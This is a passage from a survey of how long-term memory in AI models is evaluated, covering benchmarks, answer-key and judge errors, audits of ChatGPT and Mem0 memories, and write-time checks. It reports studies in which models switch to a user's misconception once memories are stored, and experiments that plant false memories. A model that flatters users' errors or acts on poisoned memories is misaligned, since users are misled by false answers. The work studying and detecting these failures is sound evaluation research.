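LongMemEval's 500 questions include some about facts that have changed. Its users often reveal facts in passing, for instance by asking about insurance for a car they have just bought. This is closer to real conversation than HaluMem's direct statements. A judge model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time. For update questions, the judge's instructions, reprinted in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), tell it to accept an answer that includes earlier information if it also gives the updated answer. This is sensible, because "she was considering a job in Leeds but has dropped the idea" is a good reply. But an assistant can also pass if it stores both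 versions, or if it never updates anything and leaves the answering model to pick the latest date. A high score therefore shows only that the assistant can find the current fact when asked directly.

A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the assistant may have missed the new fact, failed to apply it, failed to retrieve it or misread it. LongMemEval can also score retrieval when a system exposes its results, but this measures whether the system found the right part of the history, not whether the stored memory was accurate.

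*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presents MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark meant to test "selective forgetting". The assistant reads a long numbered list of facts in which later entries contradict earlier ones, and is told to trust the entry with the higher number. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of several. On the longest list, Mem0 correctly answered 18% of the single-fact questions and 2% of the chained ones, while Zep answered 7% and 3%. GPT-4o-mini, the model both systems ran on, scored 45% and 5% when it read as much of the list as fit in its context window.

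These scores are weak evidence of how well a system updates its memories. The facts are about the world rather than the user, so a system built to remember a user may not store them. To save money, the researchers also gave Mem0 and Zep the list in pieces eight times as long as those they gave simpler search methods.

Some of the questions are also faulty. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a simple program that keeps the newest statement about each fact, without using a language model. It answered 80% of the 800 questions correctly. For 67 of the rest, the official answer depends on a fact that the list has since overwritten. In one example, the list gives the capital of India first as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi, so an assistant that updates perfectly will get the question wrong. About a third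 of the chained questions on the longest list have this fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the lists directly, correctly answered 85% of the questions that the program could solve and 10% of the 67.

A system may get a perfect score without updating any memories. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) ran part of the test on its own memory system, with and without a language model to handle changes to stored memories. The scores were identical because the questions never triggered a change. The system answered all the single-fact questions correctly but got most of the chained ones wrong. Chained questions mainly test reasoning over several facts, so rewriting the update prompt is a poor first response to a low score on them.

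*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) measures how much a model relies on outdated memories, with higher scores meaning more reliance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 16.3 with the full dialogue, 41.4 with the memory system Mem0 and 48.6 with another, LightMem. Memory systems didn't always raise the score, though. Qwen3-8B scored 56.2 with the full dialogue and between 50.6 and 69.9 with memory systems, so at least one system helped it slightly. The scores are based on the model's answers, so they can't distinguish a missed update from a case where the old and new versions are both stored.

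### Corrections from the user and from the assistant

Sometimes the facts haven't changed and the user was simply mistaken. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and passed them to three memory systems. A model then answered a related question with the stored memories in view. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right without any memories switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the rates for moral dilemmas:

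| Conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supports the user's view | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant objects and the user doesn't give way | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant objects and the user accepts the correction | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

All three systems responded strongly when users corrected themselves. Mem0 hardly responded to the assistant's objections, probably because it extracted memories mainly from the user's messages. A memory that the user holds a view is still supported if the user never gave it up, but it omits that the assistant disputed the view. Without that information, a later model may take the view as a guide to the right answer.

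Storing the assistant's messages helps but can create a new error. When the researchers relabelled these messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them, the rate in their standard conversations fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. But Mem0 then typically recorded the misconception and its correction as a single conflicting view held by the user.

In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the wrong answer 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% of the time with Mem0. Live in the Future's *AI Memory Amplifies Sycophancy 25×* interprets this 25-fold rise as showing that memory preserves misconceptions 25 times more faithfully than corrections. The experiment didn't measure that, because it scored the model's answers rather than the stored memories. Each correction also came in the same conversation as the misconception, so the experiment tested how memories are extracted more than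 how they are updated. A test of updating would need to give the correction in a later session and check the stored memory before and after it.

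## Tracing wrong answers back to false memories

Because most memory benchmarks score only answers, a developer who wants to fix a wrong answer first has to find the step that caused it. Four questions, which extend MemFail's checks back to the conversation itself, will usually find it if asked in order:

1. Did the conversation contain the fact that the right answer needed? If not, the assistant should have asked, or admitted that it didn't know.
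2. Does the store contain that fact? If not, extraction missed or distorted it, or an update destroyed it. Copies of the store from before and after each session show which.
3. Did retrieval select it?
4. Did the model use it correctly?

Suppose the user in the Leeds example later asks for dinner ideas because her sister Ana is visiting. The assistant suggests pasta with walnut pesto and offers to leave the nuts out of the user's portion "because of your allergy". But the user had said in the first session that Ana is the one with the nut allergy. The tester can check the memory store to see whether a false memory caused the error.

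| Allergy memories in the store | Allergy memories retrieved | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Only "Has a nut allergy" | The same | Extraction |
| Only "Has a nut allergy", although an earlier copy of the store names Ana | The same | Update |
| One that names Ana, and "Has a nut allergy" | Only "Has a nut allergy" | Retrieval, and also extraction |
| Only one that names Ana | The same | Answer |

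In the third row, two steps failed, but the four questions reveal only one of the failures because they trace the fact needed for the answer, and that fact did reach the store. To find the false memory as well, the tester has to start from the answer, find the memory behind each statement it makes about the user, and check that memory against the conversation.

A tester who suspects extraction can then check by writing the correct memory into the store by hand and asking the question again. If the new answer leaves out the walnuts, the missing memory was at least part of the cause. If it still includes them, a later step has failed too, or the false memory is still affecting the answer.

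Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, applied this kind of correction to an assistant that remembers images as well as text. The assistant had given 467 wrong answers on Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with pictures. The researchers replaced the output of each step with a correct one and checked whether the answer became correct. They traced 394 of the wrong answers this way: 34% to retrieval, 18% to extraction, 10% to updates and 38% to the answering step. They could not identify a cause for the other 73.

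Asking a question only once can mislead, because a model's answers vary by chance. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in an assistant's memories, and the assistant gave 267 wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. When they corrected only the planted error, 209 of these answers became correct again. Another 55 were chance changes, or also occurred after an edit that only reordered sentences. Without these checks, a tester would have blamed the planted errors for all 267, although about a fifth had nothing to do with them.

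An assistant's own account of its sources does little to reveal that a memory is false. When a planted memory contained a wrong value and the answer was wrong, the model cited that memory as its evidence 97% of the time. When asked to check its work, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases, because the answer matched the memory. When the researchers told it that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step rather than to the memory. If a false memory is consistent with the rest of the store, only a comparison with the original conversation can expose it.

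### False answers and missing answers in HaluMem

HaluMem uses 3,467 questions to test the whole process, from storing memories to answering with them. For most systems, GPT-4o answers each question from 20 retrieved memories, and a judge model labels the answer correct, hallucinated or omitted. In one example of a hallucinated answer, Barbara has told her assistant about her promotion to Senior Researcher, but the system later gives her job title as Lead Research Scientist. An answer counts as omitted if it is incomplete, or if the system replies "I don't know" when the conversation contained the answer.

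| System | Version | Recall at extraction | Accuracy of stored memories | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Omitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | Medium | 74.1% | 59.6% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Zep | Medium | Not measured | Not measured | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Supermemory | Medium | 41.5% | 60.8% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Mem0 | Medium | 42.9% | 60.9% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
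| Memobase | Medium | 14.6% | 32.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | Long | 81.9% | 43.8% | 64.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| Supermemory | Long | 53.0% | 29.7% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| Zep | Long | Not measured | Not measured | 50.2% | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| Memobase | Long | 6.2% | 25.6% | 33.6% | 29.5% | 37.0% |
| Mem0 | Long | 3.2% | 46.0% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations build up during extraction and updates and then carry over into answers. The systems with the best recall do tend to give the most correct answers. But that is mostly a relationship between missing memories and missing answers, as Mem0's results show. Between Medium and Long, its recall fell from 42.91% to 3.23%. Omitted answers roughly doubled, from 27.81% to 54.60%, while hallucinated answers fell slightly, from 19.17% to 17.29%. (In the version of Mem0 that uses a graph, they rose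 slightly, from 19.28% to 21.82%.)

Supermemory is the better test of whether false memories lead to false answers, because it stored far more false memories on Long. The accuracy of its memories fell by half, but its rate of hallucinated answers stayed at 22.2%. None of the questions would have been about the memories drawn from Long's irrelevant dialogue.

More accurate memories don't guarantee better answers either. *MemGuard* reports memory accuracy of 89.5% on Medium, 30 points above MemOS, but its system answered fewer questions correctly than MemOS (59.5%) and gave slightly more hallucinated answers (16.3%). MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini while the others used GPT-4o, so a weaker answering model may have cancelled out the benefit.

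A missing memory can also lead to a false answer if the model guesses instead of saying it doesn't know. This may partly explain why Memobase, with low recall, had the most hallucinated answers. The answering prompts may encourage guessing. Chen and colleagues took them from each system's public code, and all of them require a specific answer of no more than five or six words. None includes an instruction for cases where the memories don't contain the answer. A tester could add one and run the same retrieved memories again. Any fall in hallucinated answers would be due to the prompt, since the memories would be identical.

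An assistant's score also depends on the mix of questions. In HaluMem, 828 questions ask about details that the user never gave, and another 769 contain a false premise that the assistant should correct. Together they make up 46% of the test. The judge may accept "unknown" as the right answer to the first kind, so an assistant that stored nothing and always said it didn't know could score about 24%, not far below Mem0's 28.1% on Long.

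These are all comparisons of totals. To show that false memories caused the hallucinated answers, someone would have to check, for each answer, whether a retrieved memory contained the same mistake.

### How labelling rules shift the blame

MemGuard sampled 300 wrong answers to LoCoMo questions and had GPT-5.2 attribute each one to a step in the memory process. When the conversation contained no answer and the assistant gave one anyway, GPT-5.2 attributed 97.7% of the errors to the writing of memories. When the conversation did contain the answer, GPT-5.2 attributed 63.8% of the errors to retrieval.

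The first figure depends heavily on the order of the judge's questions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that false memories cause invented answers. For an unanswerable question, the judge first decides whether any stored memory, even one "only loosely related", could plausibly have been the source of the answer. If so, the case counts as a writing error, and the judge labels it either an invented memory or an unjustified inference. Neither label covers a true memory that the model misused. The judge considers retrieval only if no stored memory could be the source, and almost no case can meet that condition because retrieved memories come from storage.

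In MemGuard's example of a retrieval error, a system asked for a user's blood type retrieves the memories that the user exercises regularly and had a health check-up last year, and the model answers "O+". Both memories could be true. But because they are in storage and loosely related to the question, a judge that followed the rules would probably have recorded a writing error before it reached the retrieval labels.

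The 97.7% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of invented answers that came from false memories. Nearly all the invented answers had some connection to a stored memory, but far fewer may have come from false ones. The 93% agreement with human reviewers doesn't resolve this, because the reviewers checked the detailed labels, not whether this order of questions was sensible. Comparing each suspect memory with the conversation would show which memories were false.

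For answerable questions, the judge works in the opposite direction, from the retrieved memories to the full store and then to the conversation. This reliably finds missing facts, but MemGuard's "retrieval" category also includes cases where retrieval selected the right memory and another memory misled the model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a different rule, instructing its judge to record a retrieval failure when a fact was never stored. The table shows how three sets of rules classify the same situations.

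| Rules | The system never stored the needed fact | Retrieval selected the right memory, but a misleading one ranked higher | The question had no answer, and the model guessed from a true memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGuard | Writing | Retrieval | Writing |
| Jiang and colleagues | Writing | Retrieval | Answer |
| *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* | Retrieval | Use of the memory | Depends on whether the judge considers the memory relevant |

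The share of errors from each stage also depends on the test. In *MemSyco-Bench*, 61–62% of errors by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after retrieval had selected the relevant memory. *LazyMem* (2026) presents a system that keeps the original messages and condenses the relevant ones when a question arrives. Three experts traced each of its errors to a stage by majority vote, after removing questions with wrong reference answers and cases where the judge had made a mistake. With the smaller of two models, condensing caused 13 of 15 errors on LongMemEval and retrieval caused none. On LoCoMo, 24 of the same system's 60 errors came from retrieval, 24 from the answering step and 12 from condensing.

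### Swapping one memory

The most direct evidence that a false memory can cause a wrong answer comes from *Memory Is a Derivation*. The study kept the question and the surrounding text the same and varied only one memory, which was correct, distorted or absent. It asked two questions about each memory, one whose answer the distortion changed and one that only that memory could answer. The models chose from a set of options, and the study averaged the results over every order of the options so that position couldn't affect them.

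| Model | Rise in failures with a distorted memory | Rise in failures with the memory missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.0 points | 99.5 points |
| Qwen | 83.8 points | 92.8 points |
| Llama | 92.2 points | 94.9 points |

The two columns have similar values but describe different kinds of failure. The researchers accepted a model's results only if it recognised a missing memory at least 80% of the time, so when a memory was missing, the model usually failed by saying it had no record. When a memory was distorted, the model could state something false, which is worse for a user who has no reason to doubt it.

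Neither column estimates how often memory errors cause wrong answers in everyday use. The researchers wrote every question to depend on the memory they were changing, and always gave the model that memory. In ordinary use, a false memory causes a wrong answer only if a question depends on it, retrieval selects it and the model relies on it. If, for example, 5% of a user's questions depended on a false memory, retrieval selected it for 80% of those, and the model then answered wrongly 90% of the time, false memories would cause wrong answers to 3.6% of questions (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9). The experiment measures only the last of these three rates, and it was small, with 39 pairs of memories.

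The researchers also tested the models with memories selected by retrieval. When retrieval returned an invalid memory, the answer contained misinformation in 100% of cases for Gemma and 96.2% for Qwen. This test is a little closer to ordinary use, but the percentages still cover only cases in which the false memory was retrieved.

Jiang and colleagues planted a distortion partway through a conversation, let the system keep updating its memories, and used ordinary retrieval at the end. Wrong answers rose by 43 percentage points, from 2% after a harmless edit to 45% after the distortion. The rise was 68 points when no other memory or image supported the right answer, and 10 points when one did. Removing a fact instead of distorting it raised wrong answers by 25 points.

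Even these figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that the assistant had been able to answer, then damaged the exact fact needed to answer each one. Some assistants would also be more cautious. In the LAPSE experiment, two models asked the user to confirm every note that was at least a month old. But the long-run effect could be larger, because none of these tests allowed a false memory to lead to others.

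### When the answer key or the judge is wrong

Scoring answers won't reveal a false memory if no question is about it, and may not reveal one if a correct memory is also stored. The benchmark also sometimes marks a wrong answer as right.

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%, so an assistant that answered every question correctly would score only about 93.6%. One reference answer names a "Ferrari 488 GTB", although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and an image caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in a search phrase for finding a stock photo, and no memory system receives that phrase. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so an assistant gains marks on them only if it makes the same mistake.

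Penfield Labs also wrote deliberately wrong answers, one for each question, and had GPT-4o-mini, the judge model in many published tests, grade them. These answers were on the right topic but missed the specific details, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It did better with definite mistakes, such as a wrong name or date, and caught about 89% of those.

Much of this leniency comes from the judge's instructions, which *ERSkill* (2026) reprints. The judge is told to be "generous" and to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference. Suppose the question is who in the user's family has a nut allergy. The judge would probably reject the wrong answer "The user herself" but could accept "Someone close to her has a food allergy", even if the assistant had stored nothing more precise. The score is therefore most likely to miss cases where a memory has lost a name,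 a condition or a date.

Penfield says in another article that it works on a memory project of its own, so it has something to gain from discrediting a benchmark on which competitors report high scores. But it has published the full list of errors and its scripts, so others can check the work, and two other research teams have found similar faults:

- *Mnemosyne* (2025), which describes another memory system, reported before the audit that inaccurate reference answers were causing valid answers to lose marks.
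- *Locomo-Plus* (2026), an extension of the benchmark, shows a reference answer that gives Sunday for an event that the dialogue places on Saturday. Two human raters marked "Saturday" wrong, while the judge model checked the dialogue and marked it right.

The audit says other researchers could not reproduce the published results of EverMemOS, Mem0 or Zep, and the makers of these systems do not seem to have replied publicly. The best evidence in the judge's favour predates the audit and comes from *EverMemOS* (2026). Five people rated the answers to each of 25 LoCoMo questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them 98.4% of the time, with a chance-adjusted agreement score of 0.891. Together, these figures imply that only about two of the 25 answers were wrong, which is far too few to show how often the judge accepts wrong answers. The test also could not reveal mistakes in the answer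 key, because the raters were given the reference answers.

Score differences smaller than the judge's 63% error rate can still be meaningful, although Penfield Labs says they can't be interpreted. If the judge accepted 63% of every system's wrong answers, two systems that were right 60% and 70% of the time would score about 85% and 89%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to under 4, but the better system would still come first. The ranking becomes unreliable when one system's mistakes are vaguer than another's, because the judge will then accept more of them. This is another reason to have people label a sample of each system's answers.

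## Auditing the memories of a deployed assistant

A real user's assistant comes with no reference memories and no answer key. An audit has to work backwards from each stored memory to the conversation that produced it:

1. **Obtain the history.** Developers can log it themselves. With a commercial assistant, users can request their data and pass it on. The record should include everything the model could read: the user's messages, the assistant's replies, uploaded files and any memories that retrieval selected.
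2. **Recover the conversation before each write.** Find the moment when the assistant stored the memory and ignore everything after it.
3. **Draw a sample.** Choose users first and then memories within each user, so that one person with thousands of memories doesn't dominate the result.
4. **Rate how well the record supports each memory**, and use human labels to correct for the judge's errors.
5. **Ask the user** about memories that the text can't settle.

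Names and places should stay in the record until the ratings are complete. If software has already replaced "Ana" with a placeholder, a tester may not be able to tell who had the nut allergy.

For each memory, the user should answer three separate questions: whether they said it, whether it is true, and whether they want the assistant to keep it. A memory can be true and still be unsupported, and people may agree with any plausible description of themselves. Mixing in a few memories from someone else's profile would show how readily the user says yes.

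To find omissions, a tester has to sample conversations instead of memories, including conversations that produced no memories. A person then has to list the facts in each conversation that a later answer would need.

### Memories from 65 ChatGPT users

Dash and colleagues used the right of access in EU data protection law to obtain real memories. Eighty ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, requested their histories and donated them. Sixty-five of these users had a total of 2,050 memories, which came from 1,058 conversations. The researchers traced each memory from the confirmation returned by ChatGPT's memory tool, called bio, to the message in which ChatGPT called the tool, and then to the user message just before it. Using a keyword search, they found that 96% of the memories followed a user message with no explicit request to remember anything.

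They then compared each memory with four amounts of context, using a word count and GPT-4o's support rating from 1 to 5.

| Context | Share of the memory's words found there | Average support rating |
|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the same conversation | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
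| The same, plus memories from past conversations ("full history") | 84% | 4.25 |

Given the full history, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups make up 9%, or about 185 memories. Counting the logical inferences as unsupported too would raise the figure to 23%, but that is probably too strict. For example, one participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o classed this as an inference, but many people would accept it. An audit should report both figures and publish some of the disputed cases.

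Two of the researchers checked 50 memories, ten from each rating, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time on average. Memories with the two lowest ratings make up 40% of this sample but only 9% of the full set, so anyone using the sample to estimate an overall rate has to weight it. Only 20 of the 50 memories came from the top two ratings. Even if all 20 were sound, as many as 14% of the highly rated memories could still be unsupported, which would more than double the 9%.

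### What the 84% measures

The study measured the fraction of each memory's words that also occur in the context, and the average was 84%. Its abstract instead says that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* (2026), an essay on how to evaluate memory products, repeats the number as the share of memories that someone could trace to a conversation.

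A false memory can score 100% on this measure, and a correct one can score 0%. If the user in the Leeds example wrote "My sister Ana has a nut allergy" and the assistant saved "Has a nut allergy" about the user, every word of that false memory would appear in the user's message. If the user wrote "I don't eat meat, fish, eggs or dairy", the memory "Follows a vegan diet" would be correct but share no words with the message.

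The table also shows that adding earlier memories from the same conversation raised the word count by seven points, while the average support rating stayed at 4.11. The ratings are therefore better evidence about false memories than the word count.

### Errors in both directions

The ratings make some supported memories look unsupported. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. The name was very probably in the file, but GPT-4o hadn't seen the file and gave the memory the lowest rating.

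Another user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character. ChatGPT stored a memory that the occupation was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, and GPT-4o rated the memory as weakly supported. ChatGPT had presumably chosen the job, but none of the four contexts included ChatGPT's replies.

Giving a judge the full history can also hide errors, because stored memories then count as evidence. When GPT-4o was given only the message "Give me bands like Nirvana", it reasonably rated the memory "User likes Nirvana" as weakly supported. But if ChatGPT later saved the memory "User enjoys grunge bands such as Nirvana", a judge with the full history could accept it as a paraphrase of the first memory.

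Dash and colleagues compared memories only with text, so they measured whether each memory was faithful to the text, not whether it was true. Researchers would need to ask the participants to check the truth of many memories, because 52% of those in the study described a state of mind, such as a wish, a belief or a fear of failure. For example, asking the participant would settle whether they like Nirvana.

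### The study of 7,051 memory updates

In a larger study from September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They searched for explicit requests in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found that 95.36% of the updates had no such request. This closely matches the 96% that Dash and colleagues found among users mostly in Europe and the United States.

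The study measures privacy risk and gives no rate of false or unsupported memories. Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, which would fit the loss of qualifiers in the LAPSE experiment, but they didn't count how often this happened. They give examples, such as a memory that a user has a persistent dry cough, without the messages behind them, so a reader can't tell whether "persistent" was the user's word. Their totals also don't show symptoms accumulating in memory. Symptoms were the main category in 16% of the conversations with health information but only 4% of the memories with such information.

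Their labels can't be used to check accuracy either. The model that classified the data was told to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was the user's own, unless the user explicitly said otherwise. An audit of false memories has to test that assumption. The labels also conflict. Of the 2,899 memories labeled as containing health information, at least 1,608 also received the score reserved for text with no personal health information.

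When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, it didn't always show the "memory updated" notice when it saved a memory. A tester who relies on those notices will therefore miss some memories.

### A Mem0 deployment after 32 days

In *mem0-vigil-recall*, the developer jamebobob (2026) describes running a modified version of Mem0 for a personal AI agent from 23 February to 26 March 2026. An audit of all 10,134 memories from this single deployment classified 97.8% as junk. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* reports that 224 memories remained after the clean-up, and only 38 of those needed no changes. The original report, with results for each batch, is issue 4573 in Mem0's GitHub repository.

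Junk memories are a much wider category than false memories. The documentation for Jamgate, a tool that filters memories for AI agents, used to summarise the junk as duplicates, trivia, one-off chatter and "dead states". All of these can be accurate. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* gives the example of a traveller who mentions being in Berlin this week. A memory of that remark would be supported, but it would be useless after the trip.

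According to Jamgate, 808 of the memories said "User prefers Vim", a text editor that nobody in the deployment used. False memories therefore made up at least 8% of the store, counting only this error. Another 186 memories were worth keeping after changes, and some of those may have been false while others were just badly worded.

It would be more useful to label each memory twice, once for whether it is supported and once for whether it is worth keeping. The two problems need different fixes, since a stricter rule about what matters would remove the Berlin memory but might keep a false one about an allergy. The audit should also count distinct claims, not just memories. The 808 Vim memories all repeat one false claim, so reporting only their number would make it look as if the extraction model had invented 808 different things.

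The small extraction model gemma2:2b, with about 2 billion parameters, wrote the memories for the first 20 days, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for the last 12. Jamgate reports that 89.6% of Sonnet's batch was junk. Only 224 memories survived across both models, so if 10.4% of Sonnet's batch survived, that batch contained at most about 2,150 memories. The 97.8% figure therefore mostly describes gemma2:2b's memories.

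A stronger model seems to have helped, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The two models worked on different days. Claude also took over an agent whose memory store was already full of the smaller model's errors, and may have copied some of them.

According to jamebobob, people in the thread disputed parts of the audit's framing and added observations. The main reasons for caution, according to Jamgate's documentation, are that the audit covers one person and one agent over 32 days and that the agent used a weak model for most of that time. These caveats have some credibility because their author has a product to promote that addresses this problem. The issue is now closed. A Mem0 maintainer replied that the company made changes in April 2026 to deal with such problems, but the deployment ended before then, so the audit's figures describe the older version.

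### Whether false memories reproduce

Jamgate attributes the 808 copies to a feedback loop. The extraction model invented the preference once, and Mem0 stored it. In the next session, Mem0 retrieved the memory and added it to the agent's context, where the extraction model extracted it again and Mem0 stored it as a new fact.

Similar faults have occurred elsewhere. One of the common accidents listed in Mem0's *Memory Poisoning in AI Agents* is a hallucination saved to memory as a fact. The release notes for Memory Braid, a plugin listed on OpenClaw's hub, describe a bug in which old prompts or transcripts were stored as Mem0 memories and later inserted back into the prompt.

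Mem0's current design could allow such a loop in two ways. First, the extraction step receives related memories and, according to Mem0's documentation, draws new facts from "input + context". Second, Mem0 now also stores the assistant's own replies, so if the assistant says "since you prefer Vim", extraction can store the preference again.

For ChatGPT, the evidence is weaker. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, because the share of matched words rose from 70% to 84% when they added memories from past conversations. But the share could also rise because a longer text contains more words to match, ChatGPT's memories share stock phrases such as "User is", and people return to the same subjects. Researchers could test this by adding another user's memories of the same total length instead. If the share rose almost as much, the original increase would be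 weak evidence of influence.

Even 808 copies don't prove a loop. A configuration file that the agent read in every session could have led the model to the same wrong conclusion each time. An experiment could separate the two explanations:

1. Make two copies of a memory store and plant a harmless false memory, such as "User prefers Vim", in one of them.
2. Run the same user messages through both copies several times. None of the messages should mention text editors.
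3. Count the new memories that repeat the planted one or build on it.

If the copy with the planted memory consistently produces more memories that repeat the false claim, stored memories are leading to new ones. To find out how, the tester can hide existing memories from the extraction step in one run and exclude the assistant's replies in another. Deleting the planted memory partway through would show whether the memories derived from it can keep producing the false claim without it.

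A search for duplicates won't find new claims built on the planted one, so a person should read the new memories as well.

### Comparing audits with benchmarks

Mem0 scored 60.9% for accuracy on HaluMem-Medium, while the 32-day audit kept 2.2% of Mem0's memories. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Mem0 does nearly 30 times worse in real use.

| | Mem0 on HaluMem-Medium | ChatGPT donation study | Mem0 deployment |
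|---|---|---|---|
| Question about each memory | Do the dialogue or reference memories support it? | Do the user's messages or earlier memories support it? | Is it worth keeping? |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | The people running the agent |
| Conversations | Written for the benchmark | Real chats from 65 people | One personal agent's sessions |
| Result | 60.9% of available marks | 77% stated or paraphrased | 2.2% kept |

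According to HaluMem's project page, its extraction test covers both hallucinated and irrelevant memories. However, its accuracy score can give full credit to a supported memory that nobody needs, which the deployment audit would have rejected.

The ChatGPT study's question is closer to HaluMem's, but the study counts earlier memories as evidence and excludes the assistant's replies. Its 77% result therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT extracts memories more accurately than Mem0. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same conversations and using the same judge to assess their memories, with human labels for each system.

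### Auditing a synthesised summary

These audits depended on separate memories, each written at a known time. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a memory summary by default instead of individual entries, and that its data export no longer seemed to contain the entries. Participants who can switch back to the old list of entries could still take part in an audit like theirs, but the results would describe the older mechanism.

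A tester can audit the visible summary by saving a dated copy at regular intervals and splitting each copy into statements. The tester then checks each statement against everything ChatGPT could have read before the first copy that contains it, including files and connected email. This takes far more searching than checking a saved memory against the message just before it. A statement may also combine remarks from several months, and the audit would miss a false statement that appeared and disappeared between two copies.

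Error rates from summaries are also harder to compare over time. If ChatGPT rewrites five short statements as two long ones, the share of unsupported statements can change even though the content hasn't. Auditors can avoid this by listing the underlying claims and tracking each one from one copy of the summary to the next.

A new account with a scripted history gives better control because the tester knows exactly what information ChatGPT has received about the user. The tester writes every message, connects no other sources, and includes a few traps, such as a trip that the user plans and then cancels in a later chat. The tester can then ask questions in new chats to find some of what the summary page leaves out.

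## Checking memories before they are stored

An audit finds false memories only after an assistant has stored them and perhaps used them. A developer who wants to prevent them has five main options and can combine them.

| Option | How it works | Errors it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the user's words | Store the source passage beside each memory | Lost doubts, conditions and time limits | More storage and longer inputs; deleting a memory must also delete the passage |
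| Record who said it | Label each memory with its speaker | Assistant's remarks stored as the user's | A reply such as "yes" makes sense only with the assistant's question |
| Separate types of memory | Keep lasting facts, events and habits in different stores | One-off events turned into general facts; events overwriting facts | More model calls; some memories get the wrong type |
| Check support | Store a memory only if the conversation supports it | In principle, every unsupported memory | Extra processing; loss of some correct memories |
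| Ask the user | Ask the user to confirm each memory | Any false memory the user notices | Interruptions; approval without reading |

Checking whether a proposed memory is supported and asking the user about it are write-time checks, which the memory must pass before the assistant stores it. A check that rejects a correct memory may create an omission.

### Keeping the source and the speaker

A model can still write "Lives in Leeds" when the user's words are stored, but a later model can read those words and see that the user was only thinking of applying for a job there. In the LAPSE experiment, a model that saw the user's words was much better at treating temporary and lasting facts differently.

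Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a memory system that saves each user message unaltered, with its speaker and time, before a language model extracts anything from it. Simple software marks exact details such as dates, amounts and quotations. The language model then proposes memories, and each one has to pass four tests:

- Its wording overlaps enough with the source.
- Its dates, amounts and other exact values match the source.
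- The person it is about appears in the source passage or is already known to the system.
- It keeps any negation or uncertainty that the software detected.

The last test directly checks for lost qualifiers, provided the software recognises a phrase like "thinking of" as a sign of uncertainty. The test of the person is weaker. A memory that the user "has a nut allergy" would probably pass, because the system already knows the user and the rest of the wording comes from her message about Ana.

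In an audit, these tests rejected 11 of 132 proposed memories, mostly for too little overlap or for invented values. That count doesn't show how many of the rejected or accepted memories were false. Joshi's main results, such as 90.19% on LoCoMo, measure the system's answers rather than the memories it stores.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* proposes MemIR, a system that stores verbatim passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims. Only claims count as facts, and each must link to at least one passage. A search can match a passage or a cue, but the match reaches the answering model only through a linked claim. This keeps the model from treating a search cue as a fact. MemIR doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim, so "Lives in Leeds" could link to a message about a job.

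MemIR's published scores on LoCoMo and BEAM-100K also measure only answers. On BEAM-100K it averaged 48.26, compared with 40.68 for the next-best system. It scored 37.5 on recognising unanswerable questions, compared with 25 for the best competitor. BEAM-100K has 400 questions in ten categories, so if the categories are equal in size, that 12.5-point gap is only about five questions.

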